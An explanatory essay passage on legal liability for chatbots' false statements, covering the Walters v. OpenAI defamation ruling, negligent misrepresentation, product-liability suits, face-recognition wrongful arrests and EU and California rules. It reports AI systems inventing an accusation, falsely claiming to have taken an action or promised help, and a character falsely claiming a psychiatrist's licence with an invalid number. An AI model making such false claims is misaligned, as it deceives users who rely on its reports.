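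Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that a statement is defamatory in Georgia only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the claimant. Cason held that a reader in Riehl's position could not have understood ChatGPT's accusation that way. OpenAI had repeatedly warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and Riehl had seen the warnings. AEI adds that ChatGPT had told him it could not open the link he had given it. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was untrue, and he never published it.

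Cason also found that OpenAI had not been at fault. Walters argued that the company was negligent to release a chatbot that it knew would invent things. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes Cason's reply that this argument would make OpenAI liable for every error "no matter the care it took". Finally, she found that Walters had no recoverable damages.

The case involved two kinds of warning. OpenAI's general notice applied to every answer, true or false. ChatGPT's message that it could not open the link gave Riehl a specific reason to doubt the summary he was reading, because a system that has not read a complaint cannot summarise it. The ruling relied on both warnings, so it doesn't establish that a general notice would be enough on its own. That matters because experiments have found that such notices have little effect.

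The ruling also leaves open what would happen if a reader believed the accusation. If a sponsor had read the same answer and dropped Walters's show, the sponsor would have received the warnings, but Walters would have borne the loss without having had a chance to read them. A warning can justify leaving a loss with the person who ignored it, but it is a much weaker reason for leaving the loss with somebody else.

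| | Moffatt | Munich | Walters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the statement | The customer who lost money | People searching for a publisher | A journalist |
| Signs that it might be wrong | A link to a page with a different rule | Links to pages that did not support it | General warnings, and a message that ChatGPT could not open the document |
| Whether anyone relied on it | Yes | Not known | No |
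| What the claimant wanted | A refund | An order to stop | Damages |
| Who won | The customer | Mostly the publishers | OpenAI |

The last two rows are connected. A claimant seeking defamation damages in Georgia has to show fault, at least negligence. According to the official German text of the Munich judgment, LG München I (2026), an order to stop an infringement does not depend on fault. Google could therefore lose in Munich even if it had been careful, but the publishers received no compensation for lost sales.

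### Three legal doctrines

Moffatt applied the doctrine of negligent misrepresentation to a chatbot, though only in a small-claims tribunal. Claimants have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that they reasonably relied on it, and that they lost something as a result. They don't have to show that anyone lied, so it is no defense that the company's software has no intentions. Warnings mainly affect whether reliance was reasonable. A customer who reads "this assistant cannot approve refunds" and then relies on its approval has a much weaker claim than the one in Moffatt.

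Product liability concerns defective goods, and courts have long hesitated to apply it to false information. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons*, two Californians relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A US appeals court ruled for the publisher in 1991, holding that the ideas in a book are not a product. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products because pilots use them like instruments. It also suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product.

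A chatbot that gives a wrong dose resembles the encyclopedia with bad mushroom advice, but one that falsely states "I have reported it" seems closer to the chart, a faulty instrument, because it reports an action it has not taken. In May 2025, in a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. Other suits over deaths and delusions raise the same question.

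A business owner's lawsuit against OpenAI over allegedly faulty legal guidance from ChatGPT may test how far warnings protect a developer under this doctrine. A legal expert quoted in Schrager's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* expects the outcome to depend on whether the product was defective or the owner misused it, and on whether a blanket warning is sufficient.

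The third doctrine applies when someone offers help and another person relies on the offer. In 1976 Amalia De Long phoned the 911 service in Buffalo, New York, because a burglar was breaking into her home. The operator told her that help would come "right away" but wrote down the wrong house number, and the police went to a street with a similar name in a different municipality. When they could not find the address, the dispatcher dropped the matter. The burglar killed De Long. In 1983 New York's highest court upheld an $800,000 award. It reasoned that the assurance might have influenced her decision to stay in the house instead of seeking help elsewhere.

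That case involved a public emergency service, but a similar rule applies to private parties. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a person who undertakes to provide services that someone else needs for protection can be liable for carelessly failing to provide them. The liability covers physical harm that results because the other person relied on the services or because the failure increased the danger. The duty can arise even if the help was free and there was no obligation to offer it.

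This doctrine fits an empty assurance better than the other two because it treats the abandoned search for other help as the harm. No court appears to have decided whether it applies to a chatbot's promise of human help. A claimant would first have to show that the company undertook to provide that help. The company could reply that it never offered such a service and that its model merely generated the sentence. Moffatt and the Munich judgment weigh against that reply, since both treated the machine's words as the company's own. The claimant would also have to show that the user relied on the promise, which is harder if the user doubted it or had already given up on help.

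### Face-recognition matches marked as leads

Police use of face recognition shows that a clear label can fail even with trained readers. The software compares a face from a camera with a database of photographs and returns the most similar ones. Police forces generally treat a match as a lead, which is a reason to investigate someone but not evidence of guilt.

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a watch theft he had not committed, after software matched a blurry image from a shop's camera to his driving-licence photograph. The report of the match stated in capital letters that it was "an investigative lead only" and not probable cause for arrest. A security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft picked Williams out of a police photo line-up. He spent about 30 hours in custody.

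The line-up looked like a second piece of evidence, but it depended on the first. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so somebody comparing him with the video was likely to choose him whether or not he was guilty. Suppose the match is right half the time. If a witness picks the culprit 70% of the time and an ordinary innocent person 10% of the time, a positive identification raises the probability of guilt from 50% to 88%. If the innocent person is a lookalike whom the witness would pick 50% of the time, the probability rises only to 58%. (These percentages are illustrative.)

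Other police departments have made arrests like Williams's. In January 2025 the Washington Post published an investigation of records from 23 departments that kept detailed information on their use of face recognition. It found that 15 of them, in 12 states, had arrested people identified by the software without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this broke the departments' own rules. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". The newspaper counted eight people known to have been wrongfully arrested after such matches. The true number could be higher, because many departments do not disclose when they have used the software.

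These records show that officers sometimes acted on matches that their own rules required them to corroborate. The label's failure rate cannot be calculated from the records, because they do not show how many officers obeyed it. The label let busy detectives decide what counted as corroboration, and a line-up was quick and seemed to qualify.

Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed to stricter rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face-recognition match or a line-up that directly follows one. They need independent evidence linking the suspect to the crime. Unlike the label, this rule specifically forbids the shortcut that led to the wrongful arrest. A company that lets an AI agent approve payments could similarly have its software withhold the money until the agent's report matches an invoice from another source, instead of marking the report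 "unverified".

### False professional licences

A false claim to hold a licence can break the law even if no one follows the advice. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented characters. The state alleges that a character presented as a psychiatrist told an investigator that it was licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number. The lawsuit relies on the state's Medical Practice Act, which restricts who may practise medicine or claim to be entitled to.

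Character.AI says that its characters are fictional and that disclaimers in its chats tell users so. That defence is weaker when a user asks whether a character presented as a doctor is licensed in their state, because the question is probably sincere. The licence number makes the claim more persuasive, although a suspicious user could look it up. The suit's allegations remain unproven, but the case tests whether a general label of fiction can excuse a specific claim that people use to decide whom to trust with their health.

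Since January 2026, California has prohibited AI products from using titles or phrases that falsely imply that a licensed health professional is providing the care or advice. This prohibition suits the problem better than a disclaimer because it removes the false claim instead of leaving the user to discount it.

### New rules in California and the European Union

A California rule on reaching a human in customer service is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Access to an employee helps customers who suspect that a chatbot is wrong, but those who believe its answer have little reason to ask a person the same question. Such access would have helped Moffatt less than one might expect, because Moffatt did phone the airline on the day of the first booking. The call was about the size of the discount, and there is no evidence that the employee mentioned the deadline for applying.

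The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, explicitly defines software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Liability does not depend on carelessness, and the harm can include medically recognised damage to psychological health, as well as death, physical injury, and certain losses of property and data.

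Warnings give companies limited protection under the new rules. According to the directive's introductory text, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, because a product is judged by the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A company also cannot use its terms of service to exclude liability under the directive. But the directive does not cover purely financial losses, so a European customer in Moffatt's position would have to claim under a different law, as would a publisher whose reputation had suffered.

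It is unclear whether a false answer is itself a defect. The new directive's introductory text states that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's maker could argue that a wrong dose is the same kind of error. The patient could answer that a newspaper only prints a columnist's words, whereas the chatbot's software produced the dose.

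The directive may help such a patient obtain evidence. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, and must presume the product was defective if the company fails to comply. If the AI system's output claimed that it had taken an action, that evidence could include the record of its tool calls.
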